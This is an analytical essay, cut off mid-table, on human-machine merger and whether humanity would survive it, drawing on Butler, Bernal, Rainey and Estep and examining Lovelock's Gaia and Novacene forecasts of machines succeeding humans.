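# The merger of humans and machines, and whether humanity would survive it

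## What it means for humans and machines to merge

The merger of humans and machines is a hypothetical future in which people and the technology they build are no longer separate. Writers have predicted versions of it since the 1860s, and computers, brain implants and artificial intelligence (AI) have since brought the idea a much larger audience. People disagree about whether a merger would continue humanity or end it. James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life on Earth keeps the planet habitable, wrote in 2014 that people might merge with their electronic creations. In 2019 he argued instead that machines would succeed humans as a separate form of life.

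The merger of humans and machines is hard to discuss partly because writers use "merger" for different things: a phone in the pocket, a chip in the brain, a mind running on a server, and sometimes a program that has merely learned from a great deal of human writing. A person could reasonably welcome one of these and dread another.

### Merger and its neighbours

In this report, merger means a change by which humans and machines become parts of single working units that neither could leave without losing essential functions. The nearest everyday example is a patient whose heart no longer beats properly without a pacemaker, though this merger involves only one organ and leaves the patient's mind unchanged. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal imagined a larger merger, in which a brain sits inside a rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart and lung to supply its blood and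 mechanical limbs to act for it. The brain would die without the machinery, which would have nothing else to steer it.

For humans and machines to merge, each has to depend on the other. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that personal AI devices depend wholly on people from the start, while people do not yet depend wholly on the devices. Because this dependence is uneven, the relationship falls short of merger.

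Using a tool changes neither the user nor the tool much, and the two are easily separated, as when a carpenter puts down the hammer at the end of the day. Bernal imagined mechanised people using similar tools, remote manipulators that belonged to a person only while in use and that anyone else could operate equally well. Rainey grants that hammers have also evolved alongside their users, but he says AI devices differ in how quickly they respond. A hammer adapts very little to the person holding it, whereas an AI device can adjust to its user in real time and prompt the user to act.

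Augmentation adds machine capacities to a human who stays in charge and could do without them. One example is a driver who follows satellite navigation but can still read a map. *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) proposed an augmentation for astronauts, a fuel cell that would break down carbon dioxide and recirculate the oxygen so that they would not need to breathe in space. An astronaut in breathable air could shut the cell off and use their lungs again, but shutting it off outside the ship would be fatal. The same device can therefore be an augmentation in one place and close to a merger in another.

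Uploading means running a person's mind on a computer from a copy of the brain's structure. Nobody has done this to a human being. Suppose a laboratory scans the preserved brain of a woman who has died, and a program then carries on with her memories and habits. If uploading preserves her, it moves her into the machine and leaves no living part for the machine to join.

Succession, finally, is when machines replace humans and contain no human part. In parts of the United Kingdom, grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels in this way, without merging with them. The machine equivalent would be a civilisation of machines that runs its own factories and observatories on an Earth without people.

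Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, counts today's large language models, which learn from enormous collections of human text, as the current state of human–AI merger because they have absorbed human values. He recommends continuing the process as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance. He has a point, since these models do inherit something from people. But people could switch a model off and carry on with their lives, and the model could in principle keep running with no people left, given power and repairs. Under Estep's definition, the same system could count as part of a merger with humanity one year and as humanity's replacement the next without changing, so the definition is poorly suited to asking whether humanity would survive.

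### Three questions to put to any proposal

A proposal to merge humans with machines may involve one person, a family line or a whole society, and writers often shift between these. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), the introduction to a collection of biological papers, shows the range. One contributor speculates that an entire society is slowly becoming a crude organism. Two others take the unit to be a closed group of humans together with its culture, and think that such units appeared more than half a million years ago. For Rainey, the unit is a human plus an AI. An implant that is buried with its owner changes one life, but if parents pass its contents on to their children, the combination of human and machine acquires a line of descent, and natural selection may be able to act on it.

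Whether a human and a machine can still be separated is a matter of degree. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, ranks relations between humans and AI in five levels. At the lowest, instrumental use, the AI's output could disappear without changing how the user habitually thinks. The second is scaffolding, where the AI organises or retrieves information but the human still supplies the goals and judgement. Shi considers this common today. At the third level, human and AI form stable routines in which each one's next step regularly depends on the other's. At the fourth, they keep shared records that make their future behaviour depend on their joint history. The top level is constitutive integration, which Shi describes as "not established". Human and machine would jointly maintain memories of events, each able to revise the other's, and the human could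 draw on those memories across many kinds of thinking.

Shi's scale is a useful check on loose claims about dependence. A navigation system may become indispensable to a driver and still remain an outside aid. Shi would want evidence that the person and the machine had changed each other, for instance that the person's recollection altered the machine's record and that the machine's retrieval measurably reorganised what the person later remembered. The scale concerns minds, however, and a bodily merger, such as with a pacemaker, can be complete without this mutual change.

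Mutual dependence between a human and a machine does not settle which of them makes the decisions. Clynes and Kline wanted automatic devices to look after the astronaut's body so that the astronaut would not become "a slave to the machine". Yet they also wanted someone on Earth, or a crewmate, to be able to trigger an antipsychotic drug by remote control, because a person in a psychotic episode might refuse to take it. The astronaut would then be carrying a device that could override the astronaut's refusal. Estep describes how control could pass to machines without any surgery. In this account, the people who run AI systems protect them, improve them and find resources for them for ordinary reasons, and in the process leave more and more decisions to them.

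### The mitochondrion as a precedent

Merger theorists repeatedly cite the origin of mitochondria as a natural precedent. These small structures, which turn food into usable energy in nearly every human cell, descend from bacteria that lived on their own. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the complex cell from which animals, plants and fungi descend most likely arose from the union of at least two partners, a bacterium and a host from another group of single-celled microbes, the archaea. Each partner had been able to live and reproduce alone, but after the union each could reproduce only as part of the larger cell.

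Biologists call this arrangement endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another and both benefit. Researchers can observe its early stages. According to Ultraphyte's *Mitochondrial Singularity* (2013), a blog post, when they grow the bacterium *E. coli* together with amebas, an occasional ameba ends up with bacteria living permanently inside it, and those bacteria lose the ability to grow outside. The mitochondrion has lost much more of its independence. Its ancestor had some 4,000 genes, and the human mitochondrion has 37. Many of the others moved into the cell's nucleus, so the mitochondrion now relies on the nucleus for most of the instructions needed to build it.

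The resulting complex cell is one organism by a fairly demanding standard. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) adopts a definition of an individual as a stable, physically distinct entity whose interdependent parts act together towards common reproductive goals, with little conflict among them. Biologists class the complex cell's origin as an "egalitarian" transition, meaning that the partners were unrelated, unlike the sister cells that make up an animal's body.

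*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, an account by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology of a 2025 article by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, likens a possible human–AI individual to this ancient fusion of two microbes. The fusion shows that two independent organisms can become one, but the inner partner gave up its independent life and nearly all its genes. The precedent can't settle which partner humans would resemble. Nothing in the biology guarantees that humans would be the host, with the AI inside, although people tend to picture it that way. The comparison is also imperfect because nobody built the bacterium, whereas AI began as a human product. Rainey's later work tries to accommodate this difference.

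### Two meanings of "cyborg"

The usual name for a being that has merged with machines is "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism". Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the term in 1960, in the article that proposed the astronaut's fuel cell. They compared an astronaut in a spaceship full of air to a fish carrying a bowl of water onto land, and reasoned that it would be safer to alter the astronaut's body. Their cyborg was a human with added devices that worked together with the body's unconscious controls, such as those that regulate temperature and blood pressure.

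Their modest working model was a capsule, developed by S. Rose, that used osmotic pressure to release a drug slowly into the body. Their article included a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one of these pumps under its skin. Such a pump could form a closed loop with a sensor and a controller. The sensor would measure blood pressure, and the controller would compare the reading with a target suited to conditions in space and set the dose according to the difference. The system was meant to run without the astronaut's attention, "leaving man free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". In the terms used above, this system is mostly augmentation.

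People now use "cyborg" more loosely, to mean a being that is part flesh and part machine. Lovelock uses it differently in his 2019 book *Novacene*. In the extract published in Nautilus as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he credits Clynes and Kline with the idea of an organism as self-sufficient as a human but "made of engineered materials", although their cyborg had a human being at its centre. He uses the word for artificial beings that will design and build themselves and have no flesh. The sentence "cyborgs will inherit the Earth" therefore predicts a merger if "cyborg" has its common meaning, but succession if it has Lovelock's.

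### Butler, Bernal and Stock

The two predictions are much older than the word. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *The Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the letter, reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*, he argued that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines ever greater powers of self-regulation, and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need humans to feed, mend and breed them, at least until they could reproduce on their own. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.

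Two years later, in "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler rebuked "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, for treating machines as living rivals. He now held that machines were extra limbs and that a human being was a "vertebrate machinate mammal", and he counted a pocket-book as part of a person's memory and an umbrella as an organ. In his view the rich had more limbs than the poor and were to that extent more highly organised. This is augmentation, though it comes closer to merger when Butler adds that people without any tools would not be human. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) follows his views into the novel *Erewhon* (1872), where humans and machines evolve together and he fears that the machines are living off their makers as parasites. A century and a half after Butler's first letter, Lovelock moved in the other direction, from merger to succession.

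Bernal, a British crystallographer, imagined a future human who would spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a cylinder, where it might last another three hundred or even a thousand years. They could connect such brains electrically, and the connected minds would come to work as a single compound mind. Older members would pass on most of their memories before they died. Bernal admitted that the existence of the ego would be "impaired for the first time". Later, synthetic apparatus would replace the brain cells themselves, and he asserted, without much argument, that this would not break the continuity of consciousness.

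Bernal did not expect everyone to go along. He gave his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance, and thought the altered part of humanity might be a class of scientists and technicians making up some ten per cent of the world's population. Science's need to recruit talent from the whole population and scientists' loyalty to other people stood in the way of a split, but he expected both obstacles to weaken with time. The unaltered majority might then keep the Earth as a "human zoo", so well managed that they would not know they were in one. Bernal noted that this outcome could be described either as a new species leaving humanity behind, or as "the humanity that counts" changing and leaving behind those who would not or could not follow. He did not choose between these descriptions, and the facts would not determine which was correct.

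Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) treats all of humanity and its technology as one superorganism, in which individual people correspond to cells, libraries to memory, transport to a nervous system and the mass media to consciousness. Stock thought its growth was good. The reviewer Patric Hedlund was less sure, and offered the Yugoslav wars as a counterexample. The comparison gives little help with the question of control, since people, unlike cells in a body, evidently make choices about where the whole goes.

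### Five test cases

Proposals like these vary too much to judge together. The imagined cases below fix the details so that readers can apply different standards of survival to the same events.

- **Implant case.** Everyone carries an implant linked to an AI. People go on having children, and each child receives a copy of its parents' AI.
- **Replacement case.** Surgeons gradually replace everyone's brain, swapping a few parts at a time for artificial ones while the brain keeps working. Nobody has any more children.
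- **Upload case.** Technicians copy everyone's mind to computers. The copies run, and the bodies die.
- **Split case.** A minority merges with machines. The rest of humanity lives on unmodified and continues to have children.
- **Successor case.** AI trained on human culture remains after the last human has died. It has no human part.

The implant case adapts Rainey's proposal, in which the merger could start without surgery. Requiring everyone to carry an AI device and pass its contents to their offspring would be enough. The replacement and split cases come from Bernal, but omit his hedges.

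Only some of the five cases are mergers in the strict sense. The implant case becomes one once people can no longer manage without their implants, and the minority in the split case has merged by stipulation. The replacement case includes a merger, at the stage when living and artificial tissue keep each other going, but ends with no living brain tissue. Uploading and succession are not mergers, but they are included because a merger could lead to either, and because someone who finds the replacement case acceptable and the upload case horrifying should be able to explain the difference.

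### What might survive

"Would humanity survive?" can be a question about persons, about a species, or about humanity as a bearer of value. A person survives if some later being is the same individual, though philosophers disagree about what that takes. A species is a biological population with a line of descent. It can outlast all the members alive at any given time, and it can end even if some of its descendants flourish. Humanity as a bearer of value is harder to define. It is whatever people have in mind when they say that the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the deaths involved. That might be love and understanding, the unfinished projects of a civilisation, or the existence of beings who can care about anything.

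Individual people, the species, and what makes human life worth having are three different things, and one can survive when another does not. If people live through the gradual replacement of their brains, then in the replacement case every person survives, but *Homo sapiens* has no new members and no living brains. In the split case the species is safe because the unmodified go on having children, though someone who thinks of Bernal's zoo may doubt that everything worth keeping is safe with it. In the successor case every person has died and so has the species, but it is still an open question whether the remaining machines have inherited anything that made human life worth having.

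## Lovelock's two views: merging with machines, then being succeeded by them

James Lovelock (1919–2022) trained as a chemist and worked for most of his life as an independent scientist and inventor. Both of his forecasts about machines start from the Gaia hypothesis, the theory that made him famous, which he developed in the 1970s with the American biologist Lynn Margulis. He was mainly concerned with how long life on Earth could last and what humans and their machines might contribute to that. He paid little attention to whether individual people would live longer or think faster.

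### The Gaia hypothesis

In the 1960s Lovelock was helping NASA work out how to detect life on Mars. He reasoned that living things take raw materials from the air and release waste into it, so the air of a living planet should contain gases that would react away if nothing replaced them. Oxygen is one such gas. It makes up about 21% of Earth's air, and living things constantly renew it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote in the London Review of Books in 2015 that with half as much oxygen animals would struggle to move about, and with twice as much the forests would burn down. Mars has a chemically stable atmosphere, so Lovelock inferred that nothing lives there.

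The Gaia hypothesis holds that living things, the air, the oceans and rocks form a single system that regulates itself and so keeps itself fit for life. Temperature is the main example. Meehan Crist, reviewing Lovelock's 2019 book for the London Review of Books, quotes his estimate that the Sun's output has risen by 20% over the past 3.5 billion years, enough to have heated the Earth's surface to 50°C and sterilised it. Lovelock thought that life had prevented this, largely by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Plants absorb the gas, and tiny sea organisms locked up carbon in the shells that now form chalk cliffs.

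In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built a computer model to show that such regulation needs no planning. Daisyworld is an imaginary planet with a slowly brightening sun, where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb heat, so they do well while the planet is cold, and as they spread they warm it. Once it gets too warm for them, white daisies, which reflect heat, spread and cool the planet again. Ordinary competition between the two keeps the temperature fairly steady as the sun brightens.

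The model works because the colour that benefits a daisy also pushes the whole planet's temperature in the right direction. The traits of real organisms need not have such helpful side effects. Watson later moved away from Lovelock's belief that a living planet inherently regulates its climate. He suggested that complex life would never have evolved on Earth if the climate had not stayed stable over long periods, so any observers would find a stable climate in their past whether or not life had caused it. Scientists now widely accept the weaker claim that living things strongly influence the air and the climate, and they study this influence in Earth system science.

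### The 2014 argument: merger as a way for life to last

Lovelock published *A Rough Ride to the Future* in 2014, when he was 94. The book often digresses, but its argument about machines has four steps.

1. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 began a new kind of evolution, by invention, which changes the planet about a million times faster than natural selection does.
2. Life built from water and carbon compounds has a limited future, because the Sun will go on brightening.
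3. Electronic life could withstand more heat, and so could last longer.
4. Life on Earth may therefore move from carbon to silicon, after we "merge with our electronic creations".

Newcomen's engine burned coal and pumped water out of flooded coal mines, so it made more coal available for more engines. The Earthbound Report's review, *A rough ride to the future, by James Lovelock* (2014), quotes Lovelock's claim that the process this began soon became "one million times faster than Darwinian evolution". Poole (2014) explains in *The Gaia guy* that the process is this fast because people choose which designs to keep and improve. The figure roughly compares how fast machines and species change, and doesn't show where the change leads. Three more centuries of quick invention might produce electronic life, or might only improve existing technology such as air conditioning. Lovelock also favoured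 better air conditioning, as he wanted people to retreat into dense, climate-controlled cities modelled on Singapore.

The second and third steps concern a far longer period. Ramapo College's *A Rough Ride to the Future, by James Lovelock* sets out the premise on a geological timescale, on which wet, carbon-based life has little time left but other kinds could last much longer. Lovelock imagined plants with silicon leaves that turned sunlight into usable energy, and electronic herbivores that lived on the electricity the plants stored. For even hotter conditions, he suggested life made of graphene or diamond. Yet he later estimated that the Earth would stay habitable for organic life for several hundred million years, barring a catastrophe. The brightening Sun might explain why electronic life would eventually prevail, but it gives nobody a reason to merge with a machine in the next thousand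 years.

Merger doesn't follow from the other steps in any case, because electronic life could outlast organic life without ever having included a human. The premise about heat even counts against a lasting merger, since a being with a living brain would fail at whatever temperature kills brains. To gain the advantage Lovelock had in mind, merged beings would have to shed their living parts, as people do in the replacement case, so merger would be a stage on the way to fully electronic life.

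According to Poole, Lovelock's 2014 book presents merger as only one of two possible outcomes. People might merge with intelligent computers in "a kind of cyborg utopia", or the computers might turn out to be such a splendid next stage that people should be happy to have made them. Ridley, in *James Lovelock recants his alarmism*, quotes a similar hedge from Lovelock, who hoped that combining biological and electronic brains would give Gaia the wisdom to take the next step, "with or without us as the lead species". His change of mind in 2019 was therefore smaller than it looks, because he was developing a possibility he had already raised and dropping the alternative.

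In 2014, Lovelock wanted humans to survive because he thought the planet had become sentient, in a rudimentary way, through them. "Our intelligence is a property of the Earth," he wrote, in a passage that Resurgence's *The Prophet of Gaia* quotes. But this reason would no longer hold if machines became as intelligent as people.

### The 2019 argument: succession

Lovelock published *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* in the month he turned 100. His old friend, the journalist Bryan Appleyard, recounts in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that he spent three months shortening and organising a 55,000-word draft that had baffled the publisher. "Novacene" is Lovelock's name for the age that follows the Anthropocene, the period in which humans have altered the whole planet.

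1. People have built AI that teaches itself, and from something like it will come "cyborgs", electronic beings that design and build themselves.
2. Cyborgs will think about 10,000 times faster than humans, and will see humans much as humans see plants.
3. They will be unable to live on an Earth hotter than about 50°C, so they will need to keep it cool.
4. Organic life is the available means of keeping it cool.
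5. At first, therefore, cyborgs will protect organic life, including humans.
6. Later they may remake the planet to suit themselves, and organic life will probably die out.

Lovelock's evidence for the first step was AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017. *James Lovelock at 100 … from AlphaGo to Novacene* (Fisk, 2019) reprints an extract from the book in which Lovelock describes how AlphaZero learned chess, go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and became superhuman at all three within 24 hours. At chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for the best conventional program. Lovelock concluded that it had something like intuition. He expected its descendants to improve and copy themselves, and to correct errors as soon as they appeared. He thought this "intentional selection" would replace slow natural selection.

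Lovelock's practical estimate is a 10,000-fold gain in speed. He thought a millionfold gain possible in theory but improbable. To illustrate the 10,000-fold gain, he says that a flight to Australia would feel like 3,000 years to a cyborg. But that number fits a millionfold gain. At 10,000 times the speed, a one-day flight would feel like about 27 years.

The premise about heat is the opposite of the one he used in 2014. He thought then that a hotter world would suit electronic life and, according to The Earthbound Report, told readers they could "relax" about climate change. In 2019 he allows that electronic beings might in theory stand 200°C, but says that an ocean planet becomes corrosively destructive above 50°C, for them as much as for anyone. *Gaia's Fever*, a different extract from the book, puts the limit at 47°C. The hope of peace depends on this reversal, since machines that thrived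 in the heat would have no reason to keep the planet cool for people.

Lovelock argued that cyborgs would keep organic life because it cools the planet. He liked to compare a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which cools itself by evaporating water. He therefore thought war between humans and machines was unlikely, and wrote in the Nautilus extract that "Gaia will keep the peace". But he did not expect the arrangement to last. The science journalist Corey Powell (2019) describes the later stage in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*. Cyborgs do not need oxygen, and might replace green plants with photovoltaic ones and with trees that bear batteries. Oxygen levels would plummet and the sky would turn brown. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock writes. He gave no firm timetable. Powell reports that the Novacene might last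 a billion years, while Appleyard reports that Lovelock gave it about a century.

### Offspring without a human part

Some of Lovelock's language suggests a merger. He calls the cyborgs "our offspring" and writes that at first they will not be separate from us. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he spoke of producing "a more efficient communication system for our brains". The publisher's summary, Penguin Random House's *Novacene*, describes a future in which humans and AI "unite to save the Earth". These passages could lead a reader to expect Kurzweil's future, in which people and AI combine.

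But Lovelock calls the cyborgs humanity's offspring in the sense that systems people built will turn out to have been their precursors. A biplane is a precursor of a jet in the same sense. Appleyard distinguishes the cyborgs from humans more sharply, writing that humans will be their parents but that the cyborgs "will not be our children", because they will rapidly become utterly different.

Lovelock predicted that cyborgs would live alongside humans for a period and then succeed them. Early in the Novacene, cyborgs would need forests and plankton, and Lovelock thought people would badly need cyborgs to protect them from overheating. This mutual dependence wouldn't make them a single organism, any more than it does farmers and wheat. Each side would reproduce separately, and neither would contain any part of the other. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* quotes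 the book's description of electronic life as "another biosphere coexisting with the one we have now".

This view is closest to the successor case among the five test cases, but it is bleaker because Lovelock's machines need not have learned anything from human culture. He was impressed that AlphaZero had learned without human games, and he expected cyborgs to "start from a blank slate" too, so they might inherit little from the humans who started them.

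### Margulis and the new kingdom

In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Powell asked Lovelock why he expected humans and AI to follow separate paths when Kurzweil and other futurists expected them to converge. Lovelock credited the view to his work with Margulis, who had revived the theory that complex cells arose by endosymbiosis. He said that different forms of life had combined and produced animals and plants, which live in very different ways. He thought of cyborgs as another kingdom, whose relation to animals would be like that of animals to plants.

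It is an odd reason to give, because merger theorists cite endosymbiosis as a precedent for the opposite conclusion. Lovelock was thinking of what happened after the merger, when the combined organisms evolved into separate lineages. The ancestors of animals and plants shared the first merger, with the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. Later, as Godfrey-Smith explains, the cells that gave rise to plants swallowed another organism, which became the chloroplast, the part of the cell that carries out photosynthesis. Plants are a separate kingdom partly because of this second merger, which the ancestors of animals did not undergo.

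If machines founded a new kingdom in this way, some humans would take machines into themselves and others would not, which is the split case. The new kingdom would be part human. Lovelock's cyborgs have no human part, so the history of plants and animals offers no precedent for them. That history supports Kurzweil's view only a little, because a few successful unions don't show how often such unions fail, or whether a brain and a computer could form one.

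Lovelock also got some of the biology wrong. He told Powell that the kingdoms formed by endosymbiosis about 700 million years ago, and in the 2014 book he wrote that "the first muscle cells were endosymbionts". Godfrey-Smith points out that the union produced cells with mitochondria, which plants and fungi have as well as animals, and that it came more than 500 million years before the first muscle. Since animals with muscles are over 500 million years old, the union took place more than a billion years ago. The mistake about muscles obscures the fact that plants and animals have the first merger in common, which the comparison depends on.

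### Whether the Earth has a goal

Both books treat humans, and then machines, as the Earth's latest means of keeping itself alive. Godfrey-Smith, reviewing the 2014 book, objects that a system can be full of feedback without being anything like an organism. He borrows a test from the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann, who count a system as more like an organism the more its parts cooperate and the less they conflict. A honeybee colony scores high, and an acacia tree together with the ants that live in it and defend it scores fairly high. The Earth scores low because cooperation exists only in pockets, which were produced by competition between living things.

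Other biologists had objected that the Earth cannot be an organism because it does not reproduce. Appleyard recalls Lovelock replying that nothing that had lasted four billion years needed to. That is a good answer to a narrow version of the objection, but reproduction matters because it is how organisms became good at staying alive. Those that coped badly left fewer descendants. The Earth has no line of ancestors from which selection could have removed the failures.

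Godfrey-Smith also separates two things that Lovelock might mean by saying that Gaia's "goal" is a habitable planet. Lovelock's official definition counts any state that a system reliably tends to reach as a goal, so a marble in a bowl has the goal of lying at the bottom. In a more useful sense, a system has a goal if design or selection has shaped it to bring that goal about, as selection has shaped the human body to hold its temperature. Gaia has no goal of this kind. Feedback that helps life is a lucky by-product, and finding one example gives no reason to expect another when a new threat arises. The Earth's record of keeping conditions steady is also uneven. Oxygen seems to have risen to between 27% and 35% in the Carboniferous and fallen to 15% in the Triassic, and the seas probably froze almost completely at least once.

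This badly weakens the idea that the Novacene is Gaia's next step. It does less damage to the argument for peace, which Lovelock could restate without Gaia by saying that intelligent beings that need a cool planet have a reason to keep it cool. But he also wanted the cyborgs to be Darwinian. He told Science Focus that whichever organism leaves the most progeny succeeds, and that this rule would probably apply to cyborgs too. On Godfrey-Smith's account of selection, behaviour that helps its bearers multiply will spread even if it would doom all life once it became common. Suppose one line of cyborgs clears a forest for solar panels and uses the power to make more copies of itself. That line gets the whole benefit, while the lost cooling harms every cyborg. Peace would then depend on whether cyborgs could make and enforce agreements, and human climate politics shows that a common interest in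 a cool planet does not guarantee that they could.

### Why the machines would keep people

Cyborgs that protected organic life might still have no use for humans. Crist points out that it is far from clear that people are needed to control the climate, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep humans out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Forests and plankton remove carbon dioxide from the air, whereas people currently add it. Lovelock gave a partial answer when he told Science Focus that humans' function is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But cyborgs are supposed to be vastly more intelligent than people, so intelligence is what they would least need from humans.

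The remaining hope is that cyborgs would like having people around. Lovelock compared cyborgs to Londoners who visit Kew Gardens to look at the plants, and thought that cyborg scientists might well exhibit live humans. But an exhibit needs far fewer than eight billion people, and enjoying it would not necessarily stop cyborgs from displacing everyone else, just as people who enjoy Kew still eat bread from fields that were once meadows.

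Organic life as a whole is not much safer, because Lovelock thought the cyborgs could cool the planet in other ways, perhaps by covering large areas of its surface with mirrors. Self-interest would lead them to protect the forests only while plants remained the best way to cool the planet, and beings that think 10,000 times faster than people might soon find a better one.

Crist also accuses Lovelock of fatalism. In her reading, he assumes that people will fail to stop runaway warming and treats the resulting suffering as nature taking its course, which leaves no room for justice. This is too harsh on his view of the climate, since *Gaia's Fever* calls present efforts against global warming "vital" and says that there is time to cool the planet. The charge fits his treatment of the cyborgs better, because he presents their arrival as evolution even though people would decide whether to build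 them. Butler, who saw the same danger in 1863, at least proposed halting the development of machines. Godfrey-Smith ends his essay by saying that the goals that will help shape the next stage of the Earth's chemical history belong to human agents, who can work out how they want things to go.

### The missing mechanism

Krzanowski (2021), reviewing *Novacene*, takes Lovelock to hold that information is more fundamental to the cosmos than energy, and that Gaia therefore drives evolution away from forms of life that need a lot of energy, such as humans, and towards forms rich in information, beginning with AI. Krzanowski objects that Lovelock does not explain how today's systems would turn into living, self-reproducing ones. He adds that processing information takes a great deal of energy, so cyborgs might well need more of it than people do.

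Part of his case is now dated. He stressed that AlphaZero was not even close to human intelligence, and he doubted that AI would exceed general human intelligence in the near term. General-purpose AI has advanced so far since 2021 that a comparison with a game-playing program is now weak evidence. The gap about reproduction remains. Lovelock told Science Focus that the Earth has no natural source of the special components cyborgs would need, such as ultrafine wires of pure metal. A bacterium can copy itself from the materials around it, but a cyborg would need mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations. Until machines ran all of these, they would need people, as Butler saw. Human prospects would probably depend more on how long that lasted than on how fast the machines could think.

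Lovelock relied instead on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Crist quotes his remark that "Moore has been proved right" and notes that the growth had shown signs of slowing. Even continued growth would not show that a chip could build its own factory. She and Godfrey-Smith also both point out that he was wrong in the 2014 book to endorse the claim that a ban on the insecticide DDT led to a huge rise in deaths from malaria. The American ban of 1972 still allowed DDT to be used for disease control and manufactured for export. Lovelock's argument about machines doesn't depend on DDT, but *Novacene* has no citations, so readers must rely on his word, and the error gives them some reason to be wary of it.

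Krzanowski also objects to the idea that evolution on Earth heads towards the perfection of intelligence. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces well in its circumstances, and bacteria have done so for billions of years without evolving intelligence. Lovelock's own opinions weaken his case. He thought that intelligent life had arisen only once in the universe, by a "staggeringly improbable chain of events", and he called human existence "a freakish one-off". If the universe were directed towards producing intelligence, one would expect intelligence to have arisen more often. Lovelock wrote that if the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler are right that the universe exists to produce and sustain intelligent life, then humans are playing a part like that of the first photosynthesisers, which set the scene for the next stage. This comparison gives no support to his view for readers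 who reject Barrow and Tipler's premise.

### What Lovelock thought would survive

Lovelock expected understanding to survive. He thought humans were the only beings through whom the cosmos had come to know itself, and that they were preparing to "hand the gift of knowing on" to others. He saw this as the third step in a sequence. Photosynthetic organisms turned sunlight into chemical energy, the steam engine released the solar energy stored in coal, and cyborgs would turn sunlight into information.

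He accepted the loss of nearly everything else. Humans would first lose their place as the most intelligent creatures on Earth, and later would probably disappear along with the rest of organic life, which had existed for almost four billion years. Lovelock thought people should be proud of this as well as sad. He did not imagine the cyborgs would grieve, any more than people mourn the species they descend from. When Prospect magazine asked him whether humanity was doomed, he replied that all species are, since they are "obliged to evolve and change". But a species that evolves leaves biological descendants, and in the Novacene humans would eventually leave none.

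Even understanding may not survive, because cyborgs might not understand anything. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon told Powell that nobody knows how all this will unfold, since nobody knows how brains work or what consciousness is. Appleyard says Lovelock's great hope is that human consciousness will be preserved in the cosmos. That is a much larger hope than preserving knowledge, and a machine's speed or skill at go would not show that it had been fulfilled.

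Crist thinks Lovelock took a "rather narrow view" of what makes human minds interesting, since he singled out their power to analyse the cosmos and to change the planet. Lovelock told Science Focus that life is to be enjoyed, and that anyone who doesn't enjoy it is doing it wrong. Yet by the standard he set in *Novacene*, the future would go well if the cyborgs understood the universe, even if none of them ever enjoyed anything.

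## Merger as an evolutionary transition

Lovelock's cyborgs would reproduce separately from humans, but the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has asked what it would take for humans and AI to reproduce together. He frames this as an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit on which natural selection acts. This is how genes became parts of chromosomes and cells became parts of animals. If humans and AI went through such a transition, their merger would be as complete as any in nature. Rainey argued in 2023 that starting one would take little more than a new law.

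### What natural selection can act on

Natural selection acts on a population if its members vary, reproduce, and pass on the differences that affect how many offspring they leave. Honeybee colonies meet all three conditions. They differ from one another, they start new colonies, and each new colony resembles the one it came from because it descends from a single queen's line. A colony that stores food well can therefore leave more colonies that store food well.

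The bees in a colony also vary and reproduce, and so do the cells in each bee, so selection works at several levels at once. Selection at one level can work against selection at another. A cancer cell that keeps dividing despite signals to stop leaves more descendants than its neighbours, until the cancer kills the body they all need.

The complex cell originated in an egalitarian transition, which joins unrelated partners. In a fraternal transition the parts are relatives, like the cells of an animal, which descend from one fertilised egg. Relatives are alike to begin with, so biologists mainly have to explain how the group began to reproduce as a group. In an egalitarian transition the partners can already reproduce separately, and biologists have to explain how they came to be inherited together. A merger of humans and AI would be egalitarian, because the partners would be unrelated.

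Rainey considers a fraternal transition among humans almost impossible. A state would have to assign people to closed groups, forbid them to have children outside the group, and make successful groups split in two while others died out. It would have to enforce these rules forever, since individuals would gain by breaking them. The groups could sustain themselves only if they evolved a breeding caste, with one woman in the role of a queen bee, a prospect Rainey calls "truly horrific".

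### Selection between groups and within them

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that relates the change in a trait to the number of offspring that its bearers leave. He soon extended it to populations made up of groups. For groups of equal size, whose members pass on the trait exactly, it reads:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[cov(w, z)]

On the left, w̄ is the average number of offspring per individual and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait over one generation. Cov(W, Z) compares whole groups. It is positive if groups with a higher average trait (Z) also leave more offspring per member (W). The last term makes the same comparison among the members of each group, then averages the results across groups.

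Suppose twenty microbes live in two groups of ten. Some of them, the helpers, release a substance that benefits all the microbes nearby. Making it takes resources, so a helper always leaves one fewer offspring than a non-helper in the same group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Offspring per helper | 4 | 1 |
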